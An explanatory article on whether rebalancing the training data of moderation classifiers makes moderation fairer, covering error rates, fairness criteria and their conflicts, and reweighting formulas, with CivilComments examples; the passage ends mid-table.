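# Does rebalancing training data make automated moderation fairer?

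## What a moderation classifier decides and what rebalancing changes

A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a post or account is to break a platform's rules. Engineers train it on examples that people have labeled as violating (the positive class) or harmless (the negative class). Violating examples are usually scarce in the training data, and scarcer for some groups of people than for others. Rebalancing changes the mix so that the rare kinds of examples have more influence on training.

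Engineers often rebalance training data simply to catch more violations. Some also hope it will stop a classifier from flagging harmless posts about groups such as Muslims or gay people more often than other harmless posts. Does rebalancing make moderation decisions fairer, and for whom?

### From score to action

CivilComments, a public collection of comments on news articles, contains this one: "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" Human raters gave it a toxicity score of 0.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020). A deployed classifier has to compute a score from the text alone, without human ratings. Suppose it gives this comment 0.62 because many comments about women in its training data were abusive.

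On Facebook and Instagram, one model produces the score and a separate enforcement system decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a review team (Meta, *How enforcement technology works*, 2022). The technology handles clear cases without human review, and people review unclear ones in an order that depends partly on severity (Meta, 2024).

A moderation system acts on a post when its score exceeds a threshold. A platform might remove posts that score above 0.9 and demote or review those between 0.6 and 0.9. The nurse comment, at 0.62, would be demoted or reviewed. If the platform raised the lower threshold to 0.7, it would leave the comment alone, even though the model and the score were the same. So new training data changes how a user is treated only when it moves a score across a threshold, and the platform can cancel or add to that effect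 by moving the threshold. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced a change of this kind, saying that Meta's filters would require "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

The review step is becoming automatic too. Wallace (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that by June 2026 large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Rebalancing changes the mix of labelled examples a classifier learns from, so it can't be used on a language model that applies a written policy unless engineers also train that model on labelled examples.

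Account moderation follows the same steps, but it uses different inputs and the stakes are higher, because wrongly disabling an account blocks everything its holder might have posted. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes systems that analyse profile details and posting patterns to find impersonators. The possible actions include restricting or disabling the account. Meta (2026) also reported removing more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace writes that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and the next day gave a different explanation involving its network security systems. Constantin (2026) reported in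 *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lose an account by mistake often find that they can appeal only to more AI, although Meta had said in March that people make the final decision on such appeals.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose a system either flags or leaves alone each of 1,000 posts, 50 of which break the rules. Each post then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it breaks the rules and whether the system flags it.

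| | System flags it | System leaves it up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 40 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 (wrongly flagged) | 912 (rightly left alone) | 950 |

The base rate is the share of posts that violate the rules, here 50 of 1,000 (5 percent). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that the system flags, here 38 of 950 (4 percent). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of violating posts that it misses, here 10 of 50 (20 percent). Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the rules, here 40 of 78 (about 51 percent).

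FPR is calculated only from harmless posts and FNR only from violating ones, so making violations rarer need not change either rate. Precision depends on both classes. If FPR stays at 4 percent and FNR at 20 percent, but only 70 of 10,000 posts violate, the system catches 56 violations and flags 397 harmless posts, and precision drops to about 12 percent.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts global enforcement precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve is a mistake. Precision does not count missed violations, and a global average does not show whether the mistakes fall mostly on posts by or about particular groups. To check that, an auditor needs the FPR and FNR for each group.

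### Why a classifier misses rare violations

Most of what people write online breaks no rule. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had annotators label 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, sampled at random within eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful, with shares ranging from 0.2 percent in the Kenyan sample to 1.7 percent in the Indian one.

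Training sets can contain a far higher share of violations than live traffic. *NaijaHate* (2024) compares 0.16 percent hateful posts on Nigerian Twitter with 31 percent in English academic hate speech datasets. The people who build a dataset therefore partly choose its mix before anyone rebalances it. Violations are still the minority in most collections, down to 4 percent in one cited by Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024) in *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*. They warn that models trained on such data predict the common class too often.

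Ordinary training minimises the model's average error over all the examples, so the class that supplies most of the examples has most of the influence. Non-toxic comments are the larger class in CivilComments, a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). They asked raters to judge "toxicity", defined as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that would drive someone out of a conversation. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for testing models under changed conditions, took about 450,000 of these comments and assigned 269,038 to training. At least ten raters had judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. Of the training comments, 30,515 (11.3 percent) are toxic, so a model that labelled them all non-toxic would be right 88.7 percent of the time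 without detecting any toxic comments.

Real classifiers do better than that, but they are still biased towards "harmless". Suppose a phrase is three times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. The overall odds that a comment is toxic are 30,515 to 238,523, or about 0.13 to 1. The phrase triples them to 0.38 to 1, a probability of 28 percent. With a threshold of 0.5, the system leaves up every comment whose only warning sign is that phrase, including the 28 percent that are toxic. If the training data had held equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, the phrase would have produced a score of 75 percent, and the system would have flagged all of these comments, including the harmless ones.

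A score of 28 percent is the right estimate for that mix of comments, and the misses come from combining it with a threshold of 0.5. The misses can be very uneven across groups. In the *WILDS* experiments, a standard model correctly classified 92.2 percent of all test comments but only 57.4 percent of toxic comments that mention "other religions", a category that includes Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists. That is an FNR of about 43 percent in one cell, meaning one class within one group.

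### Four ways to change the mix

Engineers can rebalance training data in four basic ways. The same CivilComments totals show what each would take to produce equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments.

Undersampling, or removing common examples, would randomly delete 87 percent of the harmless comments, about 208,000. This would speed up training, but the model would lose whatever it could have learned from the deleted comments about how varied harmless speech is.

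Oversampling, or repeating rare examples, keeps every comment and copies the toxic ones until each appears nearly eight times on average. Zhang and colleagues give overfitting as the main drawback of copying too often, because the model memorises particular comments instead of learning what makes a comment toxic.

Weighting the loss leaves the data unchanged. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's prediction is on an example. Engineers can multiply it by about 7.8 for every toxic comment, so that 30,515 toxic comments carry the same total weight as 238,523 harmless ones. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses "reweighting" for a slightly different method, which draws rare examples more often when filling the small batches on which the model trains, so that each batch is balanced on average. In practice,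 this is closer to repeating rare examples than to weighting the loss.

Engineers can add examples by collecting more posts or generating new ones. Zhang and colleagues did both. They borrowed abusive posts from other datasets, and they rewrote existing ones by replacing abusive words with similar entries from a lexicon of 3,331 terms. Borrowed posts may come from a platform where people write differently. Rewritten posts stay close to their originals, and when the software swaps words at random, most of the words it changes are not abusive. Engineers can also add harmless posts, such as posts that mention gay people, to weaken a link the classifier has learned between a word and the toxic label.

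Removing, repeating or weighting existing labelled examples changes how much each one matters in training, but adds no new evidence about what abuse looks like.

### Few violations, or unequal groups

Any of these operations requires choosing what to balance, and "unbalanced data" can mean two different things. Idrissi and colleagues split the CivilComments training data by whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black or White.

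| Training comments | Toxic | Harmless | Total | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention an identity | 17,784 | 90,337 | 108,121 | 16.4% |
| Mention none | 12,731 | 148,186 | 160,917 | 7.9% |
| All | 30,515 | 238,523 | 269,038 | 11.3% |

The bottom row shows class imbalance, meaning that few comments overall are toxic. The two rows above it show group imbalance, meaning that the groups differ in size and, more importantly, in base rate. Fixing class imbalance can leave group imbalance in place. If engineers copy every toxic comment eight times, toxic comments will still be more common among those that mention an identity than among the rest. Conversely, if they bring both groups to the same base rate of 11.3 percent, toxic comments will be as scarce overall as before.

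Group imbalance matters because a classifier can treat an identity word as evidence of toxicity. In the earlier example, a phrase is three times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones. If that ratio holds in both groups, the classifier gives a comment containing the phrase a 37 percent probability of being toxic when it mentions an identity, and about 20 percent when it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.3, the system flags only the comment that mentions an identity. The gap arises entirely because comments that mention an identity are more often toxic in the training data. Each estimate is accurate on average for its group, but the system can still flag a harmless comment that someone writes about their own religion. Whether such a gap counts as unfair depends on the fairness measure.

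An engineer who balances comments that mention any identity against all other comments also treats groups that differ in toxicity rate and size as one. In the *WILDS* test data, whose proportions resemble those of the training data, 31.5 percent of comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 9.4 percent of those that mention Christians. The test data has 2,270 toxic comments that mention women but only 520 that mention other religions.

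The proportions also don't reflect ordinary conversation. Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of the comments for identity labelling so that raters would see identity content often. That probably helps explain why 40 percent of the training comments mention an identity.

### Mention, author and target

Raters sorted the comments in CivilComments into groups by what the text refers to, so a comment about Black people belongs to the "Black" group whoever wrote it. *WILDS* states this explicitly and notes that the approach suits anonymous forums, where nobody knows the users' demographics. Grouping comments by author is a separate task with its own problems. For example, several kinds of language software have performed worse on African-American Vernacular English than on Standard American English, and a post in that dialect may not contain any identity word.

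The groups a post mentions may also differ from its target, the group it attacks. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), a study of underreporting that also used CivilComments, points out that a toxic comment with an identity label is not necessarily toxic towards that identity. For example, a comment that defends Muslims but insults the journalist who wrote the article counts as toxic and as mentioning Muslims. Grouping posts by target requires people to read them and identify who is being attacked. Tonneau and colleagues asked their annotators to do this for every hateful tweet.

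The same change to the training data can help under one of these definitions and do harm under another. Suppose a platform adds thousands of harmless posts containing the word "gay". The system should then give lower scores to harmless posts that mention gay people, and wrongly flag fewer of them. But it may also give lower scores to attacks on gay people, who would then see more abuse. The added posts would not help a gay user who posts only about football and gets flagged for slang.

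## Choosing a fairness measure for moderation decisions

### Wrongful flags and missed violations

In the earlier example, the system flags comments containing a certain phrase only if they also mention an identity. About 63 percent of the comments it flags are harmless, and the people who wrote them lose reach or have the comment removed. Writers in the other group are never wrongly flagged, but one in five of their comments is toxic and stays up, so the people it attacks get no protection.

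The false positive rate (FPR) measures how often the system removes harmless posts, which silences their authors, and the false negative rate (FNR) measures how often it misses abusive posts, which leaves their targets unprotected. Ideally, an auditor would compare FPR across groups of authors and FNR across groups of targets. The identity labels in CivilComments record who a comment mentions, so researchers who use them have to group comments that way for both rates.

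*Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of moderation for posts that combine media such as text and images, compares the false negative rate (FNR) with the false positive rate (FPR) to see whether a model tends toward under-detection or over-moderation. Even when the two rates are equal, the numbers of people harmed can differ. If 50 of 1,000 posts violate the rules and both rates are 10 percent, the system misses 5 violations and wrongly flags 95 harmless posts.

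Researchers disagree about whether missing hate speech or flagging harmless posts deserves more attention. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) argues that most current systems recognise harmless posts well but miss too much hate, which harms marginalised communities. But *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that in every language it examined, full automation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss a substantial share of hate speech. On average, 38 percent of the tweets in the top 0.5 percent by hate score were offensive but not hateful, with profane or aggressive language that didn't target a protected group.

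### What each criterion requires

The table gives the main fairness criteria for two groups, a and b. A group's flag rate is the share of all its posts that the system flags.

| Criterion | Requirement | What a failure means in moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | flag rate(a) = flag rate(b) | The system acts on a larger share of one group's posts |
| Equal opportunity | FPR(a) = FPR(b) | Harmless posts in one group face more wrongful flags |
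| Equalized odds | FPR(a) = FPR(b) and FNR(a) = FNR(b) | One group has more wrongful flags, more missed violations or both |
| Predictive parity | precision(a) = precision(b) | A flag is more often a mistake in one group |
| Calibration within groups | Of the posts scored s, a share s violate the rules, in a and in b | A score overstates or understates the risk in some group |
| Worst-group accuracy | Maximise the smallest of 1 − FPR(a), 1 − FNR(a), 1 − FPR(b) and 1 − FNR(b) | A low value means that the system does badly in at least one cell |

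The term "equal opportunity" is easy to misread. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines it for decisions with an "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan. Among people who would repay, each group should have the same chance of getting the loan. In moderation, the favourable outcome is being left alone, and people who post harmless things deserve it, so equal opportunity means equal FPR. Applying the loan formula with "violating" as the positive class equalises FNR instead, which is a guarantee to the targets of abuse. Borkan and colleagues use the term in this second sense, so readers may need to check which error rate a toxicity paper has equalised.

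Equalized odds requires the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) to each be the same across groups. A perfect classifier satisfies it, but so does a useless one that flags nothing, because its FPR is 0 percent and its FNR is 100 percent in every group.

Demographic parity can rule out even a perfect classifier. In the CivilComments training data, 16.4 percent of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9 percent of the rest. To flag equal shares, a system would have to leave up toxic comments in one group or flag harmless ones in the other. But Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that the criterion doesn't depend on the true labels, so it still works when nobody trusts them. If raters wrongly mark a dialect as toxic, the problem will show up in the flag rate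 but not in an FPR calculated from their labels.

Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups, so it concerns only the posts that the system flags. A system could satisfy it while missing nearly all the abuse in one group. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), the model Laya had 72.3 percent precision on one hate speech dataset but caught only 6.1 percent of the violations.

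Calibration within groups doesn't guarantee equal precision either. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.9. If one group's removed posts mostly score 0.99 and the other's mostly score 0.91, precision will be about 99 percent in one and 91 percent in the other, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups. Reweighting the training data also usually damages calibration.

Worst-group accuracy is accuracy in the cell where the system does worst. Its name uses "group" because that is what Idrissi and colleagues call each combination of class and attribute. A system that flags nothing scores zero on this measure. However, the measure depends only on the worst cell. If a system misses 43 percent of toxic comments about one religion, its FPR on harmless comments about another could rise from 4 to 16 percent without changing its worst-group accuracy.

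All the criteria based on error rates compare groups on different posts, and one group's posts may be harder to judge. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed that difference by using 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a hate speech test suite, and changing only which of seven groups each sentence was about. All four large language models they tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 0.95. Yet one, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence as hateful when it was about any other group.

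Most of the apparent gaps in false positive rate (FPR) disappeared when groups were compared on sentences with the same wording. The gaps came largely from reclaimed slurs, which the test suite includes only for some groups. These flags are still errors, because a gay user who loses a post over a reclaimed slur has lost a harmless post. The ordinary FPR measures how much harm each group suffers, and matched sentences help explain it.

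### Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

Suppose a group has N posts and a base rate of p. The system catches N × p × (1 − FNR) violations and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR harmless posts. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

If both CivilComments groups have the error rates from the earlier table, an FPR of 4 percent and an FNR of 20 percent, the system satisfies equalized odds.

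| Per 1,000 comments | Toxic | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention an identity | 164 | 131 | 33 | 80% |
| Mention none | 79 | 63 | 37 | 63% |

A harmless comment has a 4 percent chance of being wrongly flagged whether or not it mentions an identity. But 37 percent of flags are mistakes among comments that mention no identity, compared with 20 percent among comments that do. The only reason for the difference is that toxic comments are less common in the first group. Someone who looked only at precision would conclude that the system was unfair to that group.

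Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the same relationship to show what happens when precision is equal instead:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

If precision and FNR are the same in both groups, the ratio between their FPRs must equal the ratio between their values of p / (1 − p). That value is 0.196 for comments that mention an identity and 0.086 for the rest, so harmless comments that mention an identity would be 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as other harmless comments. The platform could instead keep FPR equal and let FNR differ, but with an FPR of 4 percent and precision of 63 percent in both groups, it would miss 65 percent of toxic comments that mention an identity, compared with 20 percent of other toxic comments.

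In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They required calibration within groups and equal average scores across groups, both for violating posts and for harmless ones. The conditions conflict because calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If x is the average score of violating posts and y is the average score of harmless ones, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p). If toxic comments average 0.7 in both groups, harmless comments must average 0.059 when they mention an identity and 0.026 when they don't.

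There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the same x and y can work for both groups, although a system may still fail to meet the conditions. If prediction is perfect, x is 1 and y is 0 whatever the base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of these exceptions.

Giving both groups the same base rate in the training data doesn't resolve the conflict, because it depends on the base rates among the posts the system judges after launch, and rebalancing doesn't change how people write.

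### Ranking measures

Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on a threshold, since platforms use the same scores with different thresholds and the choice can drastically change the results. They started from AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen violating post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and 0.5 is what random scores would give. They then calculated it on three parts of the data:

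- Subgroup AUC compares violating and harmless posts within the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares violating posts from outside the group with harmless posts from inside it. A low value warns of wrongful flags for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless posts from outside the group with violating posts from inside it. A low value warns of missed violations in the group.

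Suppose a system scores eight posts, and engineers then retrain it.

| Posts | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Mention Muslims, harmless | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.56, 0.58 |
| Mention Muslims, violating | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Other, harmless | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| Other, violating | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.80 |

Before retraining, subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1. BPSN AUC is 0.75 because one of its four pairs is in the wrong order, with the harmless post at 0.70 scoring above the violating post at 0.60. After retraining, all four pairs are in the right order and BPSN AUC rises to 1.

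But at a threshold of 0.55, the system used to flag one of the two harmless posts that mention Muslims, and now it flags both. The FPR for these posts has risen from 50 to 100 percent, even though the ranking measure designed to detect wrongful flags is now perfect. The new scores are better in that a threshold of 0.59 would now separate all eight posts correctly, but users will benefit only if the platform moves the threshold.

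*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) showed that equal AUCs guarantee only that two groups' error rates are equal at some threshold, which nobody knows in advance. In the paper's lending example, creditworthy people from two groups are equally likely to rank above a bad borrower. But a lender with a threshold of 0.85 rejects 30 percent of creditworthy people in one group and 60 percent in the other. The rates are equal only at 0.72, where about a quarter of bad borrowers would also get a loan.

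AUC can also miss a bias that shifts a group's scores without ranking any harmless post above a toxic one. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which compares the scores of posts of the same class inside and outside the group. They tested an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, on simple sentences built from 50 identity terms. For "black", BPSN AUC was nearly perfect at 0.99, but the average equality gap for harmless sentences was 0.26. A harmless sentence containing "black" therefore outscored a harmless sentence with another term about 76 percent of the time. A platform with a low threshold could wrongly flag more of the harmless sentences containing "black".

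Ranking measures are useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold. They can't show whether a live system has become fairer.

### Ratios and differences

There is more than one way to measure a gap between groups, even with the right error rate. Suppose retraining makes a system flag more posts of every kind.

| | FPR, no identity mentioned | FPR, identity mentioned | Ratio | Difference |
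|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 points |
| After | 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points |

The ratio has halved, so a team that reports ratios could announce an improvement, even though the difference has grown and harmless posts in both groups are now wrongly flagged more often. Reversing the change would double the ratio, even though both groups would be better off.

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios to differences because a one-point difference means little between 50 and 51 percent but a lot between 1 and 2 percent. Ratios also match the way epidemiologists compare risks. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends differences, because ratios grow very fast when outcomes are rare and are harder to interpret. Than accepts part of this objection and sets a minimum value for the denominator, because negligible fluctuations can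 produce a large ratio when both rates are tiny. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) combines a ratio with an absolute measure.

Common rules of thumb work badly in moderation. The US "four-fifths rule" for employment says that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of another's. If "selection" means leaving a harmless post alone, the rates before retraining are 96 and 99 percent. Their ratio of 0.97 passes, even though one group's harmless posts are wrongly flagged four times as often. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a research convention that treats a difference in flag rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. Both rows of the table would pass if that convention were applied to FPR. Publishing both groups' rates is safer, since readers can calculate the ratio and the difference from them.

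### Several kinds of violation

Platforms rarely sort posts into just "violating" and "harmless". They may remove threats and report them to the police, but only demote spam. Suppose people post 100 threats against each of two groups, and the system labels them like this:

| Label given to 100 threats | Threat | Spam | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against group a | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Against group b | 50 | 40 | 10 |

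A two-class measure counts both "threat" and "spam" as violating, so the false negative rate is 10 percent for both groups. But the system labels 40 threats against group b as spam, so people in that group get much less protection. Equalized odds for several categories would show this as a gap of 30 percentage points, because it requires each true category to receive each label at the same rate in every group.

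Grazioso and colleagues tested how much disparity can go undetected with a two-class fairness measure. They trained classifiers on income data and on student records, with three outcomes in each, and calculated the largest gap between groups across all outcomes. They then recalculated the gap with one outcome against the other two combined. The two-class version usually understated the disparity, by up to about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but occasionally overstated it, by up to 0.16.

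Some of the understatement arises because the full measure is the worst gap anywhere, while a two-class measure covers only one outcome. An auditor who checked every outcome in turn and reported the worst gap would recover the full figure for demographic parity, but not always for equalized odds. For students grouped by gender and international status, the full equalized odds gap was 0.61, while the largest of the three two-class gaps from the same model was 0.45. The experiments didn't involve moderation, so the size of the error may differ in moderation, but the cause would be the same in any system that merges categories leading to different actions.

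### Which measure should decide

The best-known dispute about these criteria concerns COMPAS, a US tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. According to Chouldechova (2016), an earlier version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, COMPAS labelled 45 percent of Black defendants who didn't reoffend as high risk, compared with 23 percent of such white defendants. It missed 28 percent of Black reoffenders and 48 percent of white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both had a point, because the error rates differed but precision was similar. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Combined with the error rates, this gives a precision of about 62 percent for Black defendants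 and 59 percent for white ones.

The case for equal error rates is that harmless authors in one group have done nothing to deserve a larger average penalty than harmless authors in another. Chouldechova showed that when a high score brings a harsher penalty, the gap in average penalty between innocent people in two groups is the gap in FPR multiplied by the extra penalty. In moderation, if a flag halves a post's reach, harmless authors lose 2 percent of their reach on average at an FPR of 4 percent, and 0.5 percent at an FPR of 1 percent.

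Supporters of calibration and predictive parity focus on the moderators who use the score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of a violation in one group and 60 percent in another, moderators have a reason to treat equal scores differently depending on the group. Supporters can also object that accurate scores produce FPR gaps when base rates differ, so closing those gaps may require less accurate scores or a different threshold for each group.

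The choice of fairness measure depends on how the platform uses the score. When a system removes or demotes posts automatically, false positive and false negative rates at the live threshold should come first, because the decision affects authors and targets, who never see the score. When the score only determines which posts people review, calibration matters more, because reviewers need to know how likely a violation is and a wrongful flag may do little harm before someone corrects it.

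Moderation also differs from lending in that equal opportunity alone is too narrow. Equal opportunity protects harmless speakers, but a platform could satisfy it while missing far more abuse of women than of other groups, so FNR also has to be compared across groups. No formula determines how many wrongful flags are worth one more caught violation. A site for teenagers might accept a higher FPR in every group to protect its users from abuse, while a forum for political debate might not.

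## Choosing what to balance, and what each choice does to errors

An engineer who wants to even out false positive and false negative rates across groups can balance the two classes, the group sizes, the groups' base rates, or every cell (each combination of group and class). These choices move the error rates in different directions, and the engineer can predict most of the movement from the training counts before training a model.

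### Four sets of weights

In the formulas below, n is the number of training examples, n(y) is the number in class y, n(g) is the number in group g, and n(y, g) is the number in one cell, such as toxic comments that mention an identity. The formulas assume two classes and two groups.

| Method | Weight on an example of class y in group g | What becomes equal |
|---|---|---|
| Class balancing | n / [2 × n(y)] | Total weight of the two classes |
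| Equal group sizes | n / [2 × n(g)] | Total weight of the two groups |
| Kamiran-Calders reweighting | n(y) × n(g) / [n × n(y, g)] | Base rates of the two groups |
| Cell balancing | n / [4 × n(y, g)] | Total weight of the four cells |

The average weight is 1 in each case, so the total weight of the data stays the same. An engineer can aim for the same targets by removing or repeating examples instead of weighting them. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) that multiplying the loss on rare examples has the same effect, on average, as drawing those examples more often.

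The Kamiran-Calders formula weights each example by the number of examples its cell would hold if class and group were unrelated, divided by the number the cell actually holds. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, illustrate it with ten job applicants. The employer hired four of the five men and two of the five women. If hiring were unrelated to sex, the overall rate of 60 percent would apply to both groups, giving three hires each. So each hired woman gets a weight of 3/2 = 1.5 and each hired man 3/4 = 0.75, while each rejected woman gets 0.67 and the rejected man gets 2. In the weighted data, the hiring rate is 60 percent for both women and men, and the overall rate is unchanged.

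On the CivilComments training data, the four formulas give these weights:

| | Toxic, identity | Toxic, no identity | Harmless, identity | Harmless, no identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class balancing | 4.41 | 4.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Equal group sizes | 1.24 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.84 |
| Kamiran-Calders | 0.69 | 1.43 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Cell balancing | 3.78 | 5.28 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

Kamiran-Calders reweighting gives less weight to toxic comments that mention an identity, even though they are already scarce. An engineer who chose it to catch more abuse of minorities would probably catch less.

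Balancing one variable, class or group, can also shift the balance of the other. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens. Suppose a quarter of posts violate the rules, and a group appears in all of the violating posts and a third of the harmless ones. The group then appears in half of all posts, but class balancing raises that to two thirds. In CivilComments the side effect is benign, because class balancing moves the share of comments that mention an identity closer to half, from 40 to 48 percent. In both cases, class and group remain linked after class balancing.

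### Different methods with the same name

Papers use similar names for different kinds of balancing, so anyone comparing their results needs to check the formula or the cell counts. Idrissi and colleagues use "group balancing" to mean making the cells equal in size, because they call a cell a "group". For Schrouff and colleagues, balancing groups means making the groups themselves equal in size, which is a much weaker step.

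The term "joint" is just as ambiguous. Schrouff and colleagues define "joint balancing" by the Kamiran-Calders formula, but also list equal cells as one way to do it. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, use "joint balance" only for equal cells, and call equal group sizes "balanced demographics". Kamiran-Calders reweighting and cell balancing give the same weights only if each class and each group already makes up half of the data. In CivilComments, Kamiran-Calders reweighting leaves 11.3 percent of the weight on toxic comments, while cell balancing raises it to 50 percent.

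### Class balancing works like a lower threshold

The odds of a violation are its probability divided by the probability of no violation, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a model is calibrated on its training data. Let x stand for the content of a post, f₁(x) for how common such content is among violating posts, and f₀(x) for how common it is among harmless ones. If p is the base rate in the training data, Bayes' rule gives

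log-odds of a violation = ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)] + ln[p / (1 − p)]

Class balancing gives every violating post the same extra weight, so it doesn't alter f₁ or f₀. It only replaces p with 0.5, which makes the last term zero. In CivilComments p is 0.113, so every log-odds score rises by

ln(0.887 / 0.113) ≈ 2.06

A score of 0.5 after balancing therefore corresponds to a score of 0.113 before it. The score of the phrase in the earlier example rose from 28 to 75 percent by the same rule. If a platform's engineers retrained on balanced data and left the removal threshold at 0.9, the system would start removing posts that scored as low as 0.53 before.

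In *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) proved that the constant is the same for every post, so the ranking of posts doesn't change and some threshold on the old scores reproduces every decision made with the new ones. They also tested this on simulated data with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. They trained it on mixes with 3 to 50 percent positives and measured how many positives it could catch while keeping false flags to a limited share of all flags. The results were almost identical for every mix. When they reweighted the loss instead, the model's constant term changed but its feature weights hardly did.

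Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) proved how to change the proportion of negative examples so that an ordinary learning method makes the best decisions when one kind of error is worse than the other. A platform that only wants to catch more violations, and accepts more wrongful flags in return, can usually get the same result by lowering its flagging threshold, without retraining.

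Real models follow the formula less exactly, especially with extreme weights. In *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, Goto (2026) studied models that recommend bank products, most of which customers rarely add. A weight of w on positive examples should add ln w to the log-odds, and the study's weights ran from 78 to more than 8 million. In a model built from many small decision trees, these weights cut a measure of ranking quality from 0.808 to 0.117, and the predicted shifts accounted for only 23 percent of that loss. Much of the loss came from scores that reached exactly 1 and so could not be ranked against each other. For a neural network trained on the same data, the predicted shifts accounted for 98 percent of the loss. The ratio of 7.8 in CivilComments is much smaller than these weights, but a kind of violation that occurs once in 10,000 posts would need a ratio of nearly 10,000.

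The ranking can also change when a platform balances several kinds of violation separately. Goto points out that weighting labels differently alters their order, even when every shift is exact. Suppose 1 post in 1,000 is a threat and 1 in 10 is spam. Class balancing then multiplies the odds of a threat by 999 and the odds of spam by 9. A post with a 1 percent chance of being a threat and a 50 percent chance of being spam then scores 0.91 for threat and 0.90 for spam. A system that acts on the highest score would treat it as a threat.

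### What an identity mention adds to the score

When a model's input shows which group a post belongs to, the last term in the formula becomes ln[p(g) / (1 − p(g))], where p(g) is the group's base rate. For CivilComments, the term is −1.63 for comments that mention an identity and −2.45 for the rest. Of two otherwise equally suspicious comments, the one that mentions an identity therefore gets log-odds 0.83 higher, which multiplies its predicted odds of being toxic by 2.3.

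| Method | Share toxic, identity | Share toxic, no identity | Shift, identity | Shift, no identity | Extra log-odds for a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
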